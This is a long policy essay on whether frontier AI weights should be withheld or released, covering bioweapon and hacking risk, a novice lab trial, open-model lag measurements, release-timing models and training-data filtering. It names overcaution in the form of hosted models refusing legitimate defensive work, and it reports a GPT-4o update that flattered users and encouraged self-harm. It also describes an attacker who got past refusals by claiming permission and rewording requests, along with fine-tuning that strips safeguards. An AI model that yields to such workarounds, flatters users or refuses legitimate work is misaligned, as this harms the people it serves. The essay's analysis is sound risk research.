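The argument for withholding is strongest in biology. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic-scale weapon using widely available materials. He says defense would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and supply COVID vaccines. That program was extremely fast by historical standards, but the pandemic still killed millions of people.

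Shevlane and Dafoe's questions lead to a similar answer. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine, so a fix may not exist. When a vaccine does exist, it spreads slowly, because factories have to produce it and health workers have to deliver it to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. Software companies, by contrast, can repair a hundred million phones overnight. Better AI on the defending side may not help enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that if models approach a performance limit in a field, defenders can no longer count on having a better model than attackers, and the outcome depends on which side the capability favors.

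Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply their conditions to disease, but these suggest that growth on both sides might eventually favor defense in biology too, if countries adopted enough protection that works against many pathogens. Vaccines usually protect against one pathogen or a few related ones, and nobody can prepare one for every virus that someone might make. Cleaner indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. Countries have barely begun to adopt this kind of protection, and in the meantime greater access to biological capability would mostly help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even AI developed for defense may speed up offense, because the same abilities serve both.

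Amodei's scenario also requires the attack to be quick, but the practical steps that Narayanan and Kapoor want to guard could slow it down. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by watching and doing rather than by reading. A recipe can't show a beginner what healthy cells look like, and even perfect written answers from a model may not help much with the physical work.

### A trial with 153 beginners

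*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the experiment in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use only the internet and the rest to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen dangerous requests. Working alone and without teachers in a fully equipped laboratory, the participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks used a standard research virus and together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

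The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

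Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 69% kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the group without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

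The models may have fallen short partly because they often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and which materials to order. Both groups of participants rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of every model, probably because videos show what a technique looks like. Participants who had AI lost some confidence in it over the eight weeks, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

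If a model multiplied every amateur's chance of success by 1.4, and the number of attempts stayed the same, a disaster that would otherwise happen once a century would happen about once every 70 years. With a multiplier of 2.6, it would happen about every 38 years. Both increases are bad, but neither is the sudden collapse of barriers that some warnings describe. The number of attempts might also rise, because people who now assume they would fail may try if they think a model can guide them. The trial could not measure that effect.

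The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. These steps make a real attack harder than the experiment, at least for amateurs. The trial didn't test whether AI helps with them, and that information would help governments decide where to put controls.

A more serious limitation is that the participants were beginners, who may be below the Goldilocks zone. A person with several years of laboratory training who has never worked with dangerous viruses is much more likely to be inside it, since they have the practical skills and lack only some of the knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts use AI better because they can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. A trial with trained laboratory workers might find a much larger effect, or it might find none because they can already get what they need from books.

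Zhang argues that developers should state which attacker a test represents before they run it. His scheme covers technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time. By those measures, the trial tested someone with almost no knowledge, excellent equipment and two months. Few real terrorists fit that description. It might be more useful to test a small group with some training, poor equipment and two years.

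The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as the worst that frontier models could do. They note that specialized biology tools released since then make fewer mistakes in sequence analysis, where their participants struggled. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. This does not show that the model would help them, but such programs have trained people and money, and a trial with beginners gives little reassurance about them.

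For biological capabilities, there is therefore good evidence that countermeasures are slow, weak evidence that mid-2025 models helped beginners a little, and almost no experimental evidence about the people who would be most dangerous with a better model.

### The balance in different domains

The direction of the balance depends on the domain, and in several domains the evidence for it is thin.

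| Domain | Which side gains from wider access | Strength of the evidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates automatically | Attackers while many old flaws remain, probably defenders later | Moderate. Mosk's data support the gain for defenders, but only under restricted access | Attackers getting equally good models before firms have fixed the old flaws, or new code adding flaws faster than AI finds them |
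| Old equipment and organizations that rarely patch | Attackers | Moderate. Theory and patching data agree, but few studies measure actual harm from AI | Owners replacing the equipment or disconnecting it from the internet |
| Detecting and investigating intrusions | Unclear. Open models can help investigators, and capable ones can help intruders | Weak. The Hugging Face intrusion is one unusual case | Fast approval for investigators to use hosted models, or more reliable AI for automatic defense |
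| Impersonation and fraud | Probably attackers | Weak. Mostly theory and individual cases | New ways of proving identity that ordinary people actually use |
| Engineered pathogens | Attackers, if AI overcomes the practical obstacles | Good that countermeasures are slow, weak on how much AI helps attackers | A trial with current models and trained participants, or widespread clean air and protective equipment |

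## Whom does withholding a model delay, and for how long?

Even where wider access mostly helps attackers, keeping a model private protects people only from attackers who can't get something similar elsewhere. An intelligence agency may build its own model or steal one. A ransomware gang may only have to wait until a Chinese company publishes an equivalent. A teenager with a gaming computer may wait longer, as may a town council that wants to use the model to defend its systems.

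### Measuring harm against the alternatives

Suppose ten attacks a year succeed with existing tools, and twelve would succeed if a company published its new model. The marginal risk of the release is the two additional successful attacks a year. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 for measuring an open model's risk this way, against its substitutes. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Kapoor and colleagues traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same two features, that anyone can adapt them and that monitoring is weak.

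If the company keeps its model private and a rival publishes an equally good one six months later, withholding prevents one successful attack. If the rival publishes a week later, withholding prevents almost none, and everyone with a legitimate use for the model also has to wait.

Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thinks withholding models is futile because attackers already have substitutes. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers obtained the man's working files from a hacked machine he used to launch attacks. He often gave Claude only vague instructions, and it looked for weak points and wrote the attack code. He told the models he had permission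 to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one of his requests and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model, running on his own computer.

An open model as good as Opus 4.5 would have added little to what this man could do, because two hosted models were already doing it for him. Its marginal risk would have been low, though that is not comforting. But he carried out ordinary break-ins with models that anyone could buy. He could not have bought Mythos Preview, and an open model that matched Opus 4.5 would not have replaced it. Commey makes a similar distinction between tasks, noting that one model may replace another for finding software flaws but not for running a whole intrusion. Uren's case shows that withholding abilities that are already widely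 available is pointless, but it leaves open whether delaying the newest ones is worthwhile.

### How far behind open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a detailed measurement of this delay in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on two kinds of hacking test and finds how much earlier the closed models with the same scores were released.

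The first kind consists of 70 short tasks, such as breaking a cipher or taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model attempted each task five times. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

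The second kind is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. In one, "The Last Ones", the attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

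AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. It trusts the network results less, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long plan. It also did little to improve the open models' performance for the tests, so it may slightly underestimate them.

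The US government's equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar conclusion on hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but on overall ability only level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private coding test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers' claims can therefore make the lag look shorter than it is.

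To measure general ability, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its *Open-weight models* lists the results over time, and they do not show the steady narrowing that AISI found.

| Who measured it | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Published January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading open models | About 3 months |
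| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That estimate might mean that the gap in hacking has stopped closing, or only that Epoch and AISI use different tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months, using other groups' data. Nearly every estimate falls between three and nine months.

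These figures are imprecise. Epoch AI's score for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, a range that includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5, then one of the best closed models. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the closed models are. The average gap in the first months of 2026 was eight points on Epoch's scale, about as much as OpenAI's models improved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 over more than eight months.

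In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) adds that a single number does not show which abilities the open models have matched. That matters most for biology, where the case for withholding is strongest. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. These tests therefore do not show how long the delay in biology would be.

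### What Kimi K3 could do

Kimi K3 was a good test of whether the gap in hacking was about to disappear, because it came close to the best American models in general ability. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together between those dates.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit given for partial progress. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. K3 didn't achieve this for any of the flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

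On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best two closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The averages make K3 look safer than it is, because an attacker can retry. If each run is independent and one in ten succeeds, an attacker needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. With a model that succeeds seven times in ten, two runs are enough. K3 is therefore slower and more expensive to use against a network like this one, but the attack is still possible. Retrying would help much less with the Chrome flaws, where K3 never reached the final stage.

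The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access and tells it to. They caution that they ran only a few tests, and that the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route through it.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests by the security company Irregular on a copy of K3 it ran itself. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on Irregular's set of long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and K3 was the first open model Irregular had seen solve one. K3 solved nothing on Irregular's hardest set, which requires new research on real targets.

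Closed models have meanwhile improved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test by AISI in which nobody had planted an attack route. AISI built a simulated company network with help from security specialists and gave the models only a goal. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI intended. If open models stay six or seven months behind, people outside the big companies could have comparable models by about the middle of 2027.

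### What it costs to run one

Even when anyone can download a model, the cost of running it limits who can use it. Lambert made this point in April 2026, when the announcement of Mythos Preview led people to call for limits on open weights. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guessed that a model of that kind might have about eight trillion weights. Serving it would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, and it might still be slow. He stressed that these were rough guesses. He expected such a model to strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", because far fewer people could pay to run it than could download it.

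Kimi K3 fits his argument fairly well. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it. At Lambert's implied price of about $100 per chip per day, 64 chips would cost roughly $6,400 a day. A small hospital can't spend that on defense, either.

But $10,000 a day would not stop a gang that collects ransoms in the millions, let alone a government. The hardware barrier therefore keeps out many people who would do modest damage but few of those who could do the most. An attacker also doesn't need to own or rent chips, because companies that host open models sell access by the token. A host can monitor and ban him, but he can then use the same model through another host, which he couldn't do if only one company sold it.

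Open models are cheap per token. AISI compared models' advertised prices for a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks and for short tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per solved task, by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

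V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5. AISI did not buy the open models' services from their developers, so its real costs may have differed. The prices also leave out a criminal's other expenses, such as finding victims and moving stolen money.

The price of a given ability also falls quickly. In the December test, breaking into the hardened network typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, the teenager in Lambert's example gets his model several months after the gang does. He has to wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones, and then for someone to fit the ability into a model small enough for him to run.

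Attackers can sometimes avoid waiting for a better model by working backwards from published fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks covered six releases of the browser, cost roughly $1,000 per release, and needed only one click from the victim. They worked even though Firefox is well maintained and Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find its flaws early. An open model that lags by half a year can evidently still be used to attack people in the days or weeks before they install a published fix.

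Lambert, a prominent supporter of open weights, accepts that hacking may become a reason not to publish some models, and he calls publishing them "morally grey" above a certain ability. He also calls the delay before open models catch up a "total blessing", because people can observe what a new ability does before it spreads. He estimated the delay at six to 18 months, longer than most of the measurements. His position therefore also depends on a delay, and he would presumably like it to last.

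### A model of who waits

Daniel Commey's preprint is an attempt to calculate when such a delay is worth having. He imagines a developer that has finished a model with both harmful and protective uses, and asks which way of distributing it would be best for society. Three groups respond:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organized criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model.
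- Opportunistic adversaries mostly will not, and their number grows as access becomes easier.
- Defenders are the many separate companies, volunteers and public bodies that protect systems. They can look for substitutes too, but often have less money for it.

The developer can host the model or give it only to approved users (*controlled access*). It can give the model to selected defenders first and release the weights to everyone else later (a *defender-first window*). Or it can publish the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will remove the safeguards but many casual users won't. In his main example, the safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

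Each group finds substitutes at some rate, λ (lambda), measured per year. A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a year. The rates for different routes add together. If a group could expect to steal a comparable model once in four years (a rate of 0.25) and to see a rival publish one once in two years (0.5), its total rate is 0.75 and its average wait is 16 months. Another route is distillation, which The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing with Anthropic's models. If that is true, even a hosted model helped to produce its own substitute.

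Commey's main example gives sophisticated adversaries an annual rate of 0.95 and defenders 0.70, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. He chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them.

His first result says when restriction favors adversaries. He adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability and gives later years less weight:

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ (rho) is the discount rate. He sets it at 0.35, so a year from now counts for about 30% less than today. A group that had the model from the first day would get 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90. Adversaries get more time with the capability than defenders exactly when the adversaries' λ is higher, meaning they find substitutes faster.

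After a year of restriction, an adversary in the example has a 39% chance of still lacking the capability, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at the start would therefore add more to what defenders can do by the end of that year. It would add most to an opportunist who never looks for a substitute, because he would still lack the capability. Adversaries can gain more than defenders if they find substitutes more slowly. At rates of 0.2 a year for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would add 3.7 times as much to the adversary, because most defenders would already have found something else.

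Commey's analysis is hard to apply to open weights because it treats adversaries' and defenders' searches for a substitute as independent. If the substitute is a Chinese model on a public website, both can download it on the same day. Any remaining inequality then comes from hardware, skill and law. American hospitals would have to obey a ban on Chinese models, but criminals would ignore it, so the ban could create the imbalance that Commey describes.

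### When release overtakes control

A faster adversary makes withholding less useful, and Commey calculates how fast the adversary has to be before publication becomes the better choice. His formula is easier to read after some rearranging. Let H be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Let G be everything else that publication changes: the gains to defenders and other users, minus opportunistic misuse and any permanent losses. Release is better when:

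G > H × ρ / (λ + ρ)

The fraction on the right is the share of the adversaries' harm that withholding prevents, where λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute. The share is 51% if they take three years on average, 26% if they take one year, and 3% if they take one month. With an average wait of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, withholding would prevent about 14% of the harm. Publication would then be better if its other net benefits exceeded 14% of H.

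If G is negative, no threshold exists, and release is worse even when every sophisticated adversary already has a substitute, because the harm from opportunists and the permanent losses outweigh the benefits of release. If G is larger than H, release is better even when adversaries could never find a substitute. Making additional defenders more productive raises G, so release becomes better at a lower speed of substitution.

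Fourteen percent of the deaths from an engineered pandemic is a much greater harm than 14% of the damage from ransomware, so the same delay could justify withholding a model that is dangerous in biology but not one that only finds bugs. Commey also assumes in this version that the harm continues at a constant rate. If the worst damage comes in the first months, before people have repaired the flaws that a new model exposes, a short delay prevents more harm than his formula implies. An adaptation buffer is meant for this situation.

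Commey calls the permanent losses in G irreversibility. He counts them as a one-time loss from publication, which in his example is 0.38 for release with safeguards and 0.52 for release without, in arbitrary units of welfare. For controlled access, he sets the loss at zero. Hosted models could also cause lasting losses if someone stole the weights or a government captured the developer, and Commey varies the controlled-access figure in later tests. But his starting value of zero leaves out much of what worries people who fear concentrated power.

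### A six-month head start

Giving defenders a head start works only if they finish putting the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey gives the chance of this for a typical defender as:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years. The first fraction is the chance that the defender beats the adversary given unlimited time. The second part reduces that chance because the window closes.

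Suppose the adversary needs 5.5 months on average, so its rate λ is about 2.18 a year. Commey's deployment rate is 2.5 a year, which means deployment takes 4.8 months on average. With a six-month window, the defender has about a 48% chance of being ready in time. The other rows below change only the defender.

| Defender's average time to deploy | Six-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|
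| 1 month | 85% | 85% |
| 4.8 months | 48% | 53% |
| 2 years | 14% | 17% |

Faster deployment helps a great deal, but doubling the window barely helps, because the adversary has probably found a substitute by the second half of the year. The first row might describe a browser maker and the last a water company with old equipment, so the same window could give the browser maker real protection and the water company almost none. Paying to replace the water company's machines would help it more than negotiating a longer window.

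The 48% depends on an assumption that deserves more doubt than Commey gives it. His formula makes the adversary equally likely to find a substitute in any month, with a 17% chance in the first. Open models have tended to trail by several months, so a very early match may be much less likely than that. If the adversary always needed exactly 5.5 months, the defender's chance would be 68%. The original assumption fits a spy agency, which could steal a model at any time, better than it fits a gang waiting for the next GLM.

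The 5.5-month figure is also a lag between two release dates, and Commey warns that this is not the time a particular actor needs. An agency that steals the weights may have them on the first day, while a criminal who can't run a model the size of K3 may still lack the capability a year later.

### The ranking and what it rests on

For the full comparison, Commey assumes that large gaps between adversaries and defenders are disproportionately harmful, and he computes the best window length. He then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, spread evenly over ranges he selected, and counts how often each policy is best.

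| Policy | Welfare in the main example (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The 43.6% is the share of Commey's assumed input combinations that favor release with safeguards, not the chance that it is the right policy. Controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations when he narrowed the input ranges and 32.3% when he widened them, nearly matching the 33.4% for release with safeguards. Someone who favored a particular policy could therefore bring it close to winning by choosing the ranges.

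The first two policies are also hard to separate. They differ by only 0.045 in the main example, and nearly a fifth of the defender-first wins across the 2,048 combinations are by less than 0.01. The best window in the main example lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and he warns against treating it as a recommendation. A long window is attractive partly because of discounting. Postponing the permanent loss from publication by 1.72 years cuts its weight from 0.38 to about 0.21, although the loss itself is the same. People who think a catastrophe in 2028 is as bad as one in 2026 would not count that lower weight as a benefit.

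The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. Controlled access comes out ahead in 25.3% of the combinations in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Raising the possible permanent loss from controlled access itself lowers its share by about as much, from 25.8% to 12.7%. Opportunistic misuse has a far larger effect, raising the share from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of misuse to 38.2% in the highest.

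Withholding a model delays amateurs longest, which complicates the arguments on both sides. Uren is probably right that after a few months serious criminals will get a substitute anyway, but that leaves open how many less capable people would use a published model to do harm. Those who want models withheld often talk about hostile states and terrorist organizations, which withholding delays less. The calculation with a million users was about amateurs, and the laboratory trial with 153 beginners is one of the few experiments on them.

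Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the number of these attackers and the harm they would do. Others include how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to get from first access to working protection, and how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, as they did for Hugging Face. He wants developers to record all six with every release decision, including whether the defenders who got early access ever deployed anything. Without those records, he argues, nobody can tell whether early access gave defenders a head start or was only a privilege for the companies that received it.

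## Can a release or a concentration of power be undone?

Commey's main example omits the possibility that a monopoly on advanced AI might be as permanent as a release. Within hours of releasing a model, a developer can no longer take it back, though people can often repair the harm that follows. But a concentration of power may stay reversible for years, until the people who could end it lose the ability to do so.

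### Copies outlive the decision

In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Deleting it did not undo the release. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online.

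Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it published a few months later, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

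A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model. But Tse and colleagues point out that many applications are built on a few open models, so one flaw can spread to all of them, while the correction reaches only the applications whose makers choose to install it. People who misuse a model won't install the correction, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

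But an irreversible release does not always do irreversible harm. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, and today hardly anyone would worry about a person who still has a copy. Every time Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, an old bug-finding model becomes a little less useful for attacking it. An old model that could help with a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer, though.

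### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a determined user who has the weights can remove those refusals. A developer who wants to publish the weights safely therefore has to change the model's knowledge, most obviously by keeping dangerous material out of its training data.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing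 power as training.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered ones and did as well on general tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training (each step adjusts the weights slightly) on 300 million tokens of text. Protections added after training had done far worse. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best of them hold for a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred.

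O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Anyone who can run 100 steps could probably keep going for little extra money. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material, since a fairly harmless set of biology documents and test questions made for research cost more than $200,000. Nobody knows how much harder it would be to assemble truly dangerous material, or how much of it an attacker would need.

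Filtering also cannot stop a model from using a fact it never learned if someone supplies a document that contains it. A second technique, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both kinds of attack when the researchers used them together. This weakness matters less for amateurs than it seems to, because a person who already has the right document could read it himself, but it matters more if the model understands the document much better than he does.

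Attempts to train a model on everything and then delete the dangerous knowledge have so far failed, although developers would find this approach more convenient. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a series of studies in which a very small amount of further training restored the deleted knowledge. Models apparently do not store their knowledge of a subject such as virology in one place that can be removed.

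### A removable module

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model store dangerous knowledge in one place from the start of training. Amodei cited this research, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in July. They add small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one module for each dangerous subject. When the model reads general text during training, its main part learns as usual. When it reads about virology, the virology module always learns from the text, but the main part learns from it only some of the time. After training, the developer can switch the module off or delete it.

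The paper's most realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialized code. Deleting a module removed its knowledge about as well as filtering did, and the removal held up about as well against a modest attempt to restore that knowledge. Deletion barely affected performance on general text. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one round of training produces 16 versions of the model.

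A company might not have to choose between open and closed release. It could publish a version of its model that lacks knowledge of virology and offer the full version as a hosted model to approved laboratories. A newspaper investigating its government, or a small country that does not want to depend on a foreign supplier, would lose very little, because neither needs to know how viruses become more infectious.

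The method may also cope better than filtering with bad labeling. Nobody can correctly label every document on the internet, so the researchers repeated the experiment with labels on only half of the data. Filtering left the model as capable on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, and modules left it as capable as one 60% of the way through. The researchers suspect that a small model's skill on any subject is mostly general skill with language, which could explain why 60% is still high. They found that larger models lose more of the removed subject.

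The largest model tested in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* had five billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to whether a model can help someone carry out a task. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in any of its products, and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate.

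Finding a software flaw in order to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it in order to exploit it, so filtering may do little to prevent hacking. Casper and colleagues regard its usefulness for this purpose as an open question. Methods like filtering therefore look most promising in biology, where the case for withholding models is strongest, and least promising in software, where defenders need capable models and can repair more of the damage.

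### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with less effect. It removed roughly half of several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this filtering, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. O'Brien and colleagues had removed every flagged document, so the most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a subject well from half the usual data. Companies that filter rarely say how much they removed, so this explanation is hard to check.

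Wallace and colleagues then tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, and used OpenAI's own best methods to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking. This version beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

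On most biology tests, at least one other open model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models. The increase may have been smaller than they estimated, because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss and so probably underestimated what the other models could do.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is far better than checking whether a model refuses, because it examines the model an attacker would have. An essay in Transformer objects that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing, used its own internal standards and had no outside oversight of the decision. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. OpenAI's test also relied on 2025 methods, and people will still be able to modify the model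 in 2030 with the methods available then.

### How monopolies and dictatorships have ended

Governments have broken up some monopolies. Standard Oil once refined about nine-tenths of American oil. The US government sued it in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. The government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. Rivals have weakened other monopolies, such as IBM. The government dropped its lawsuit against IBM in 1982 after 13 years, but companies that made small computers and software for them took away much of IBM's power.

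Courts can still give an AI company orders, and its competitors are only months behind, so both remedies for a concentration of power remain available. The company would become much harder to control if the government could not function without its models, or if its AI improved the next generation too quickly for anyone to catch up. Until then, an AI monopoly would be expensive and unfair, but people have corrected monopolies before.

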